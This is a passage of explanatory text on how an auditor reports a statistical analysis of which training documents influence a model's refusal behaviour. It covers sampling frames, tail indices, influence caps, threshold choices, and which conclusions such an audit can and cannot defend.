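The sampling frame is the list of documents that could have been selected. The audit's conclusions don't apply to documents outside it, so the auditor should report what was left out and why. The 30 million left-out licensed documents could contain most of the influence on the refusal, and even a perfect analysis of the other billion wouldn't reveal it. The auditor should also report whether they scored single documents or groups of near-duplicates, since the two can have different tail indices.

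When the result depends on the threshold, an auditor who tries many thresholds can pick the one with the most reassuring answer. Reporting the whole range prevents this. The report should also give the amount of influence at unseen sizes, which is about 59 here without the cap.

The report should justify the cap as well as state it. In this example, the cap is the largest influence expected under the tail model for a corpus of this size, so it is not independent evidence. The report should therefore show how the answer changes if the cap is ten times higher.

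With these details, the auditor could defend two main conclusions:

- With 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 600 documents in the sampling frame score higher than the largest score in the sample, 0.064. This doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.
- If the power law continues up to an influence of 4.0 and stops there, documents with an influence above 0.064 hold between about 12 and 28 percent of the tail influence, for tail indices from 1.39 down to 1.17.

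The auditor couldn't defend a claim that the corpus is safe, or that no single document has much effect on the refusal. The second conclusion also depends on the retraining checks. If the measured effects are only weakly related to the scores, the auditor should withdraw that conclusion and describe the first as applying only to scores.
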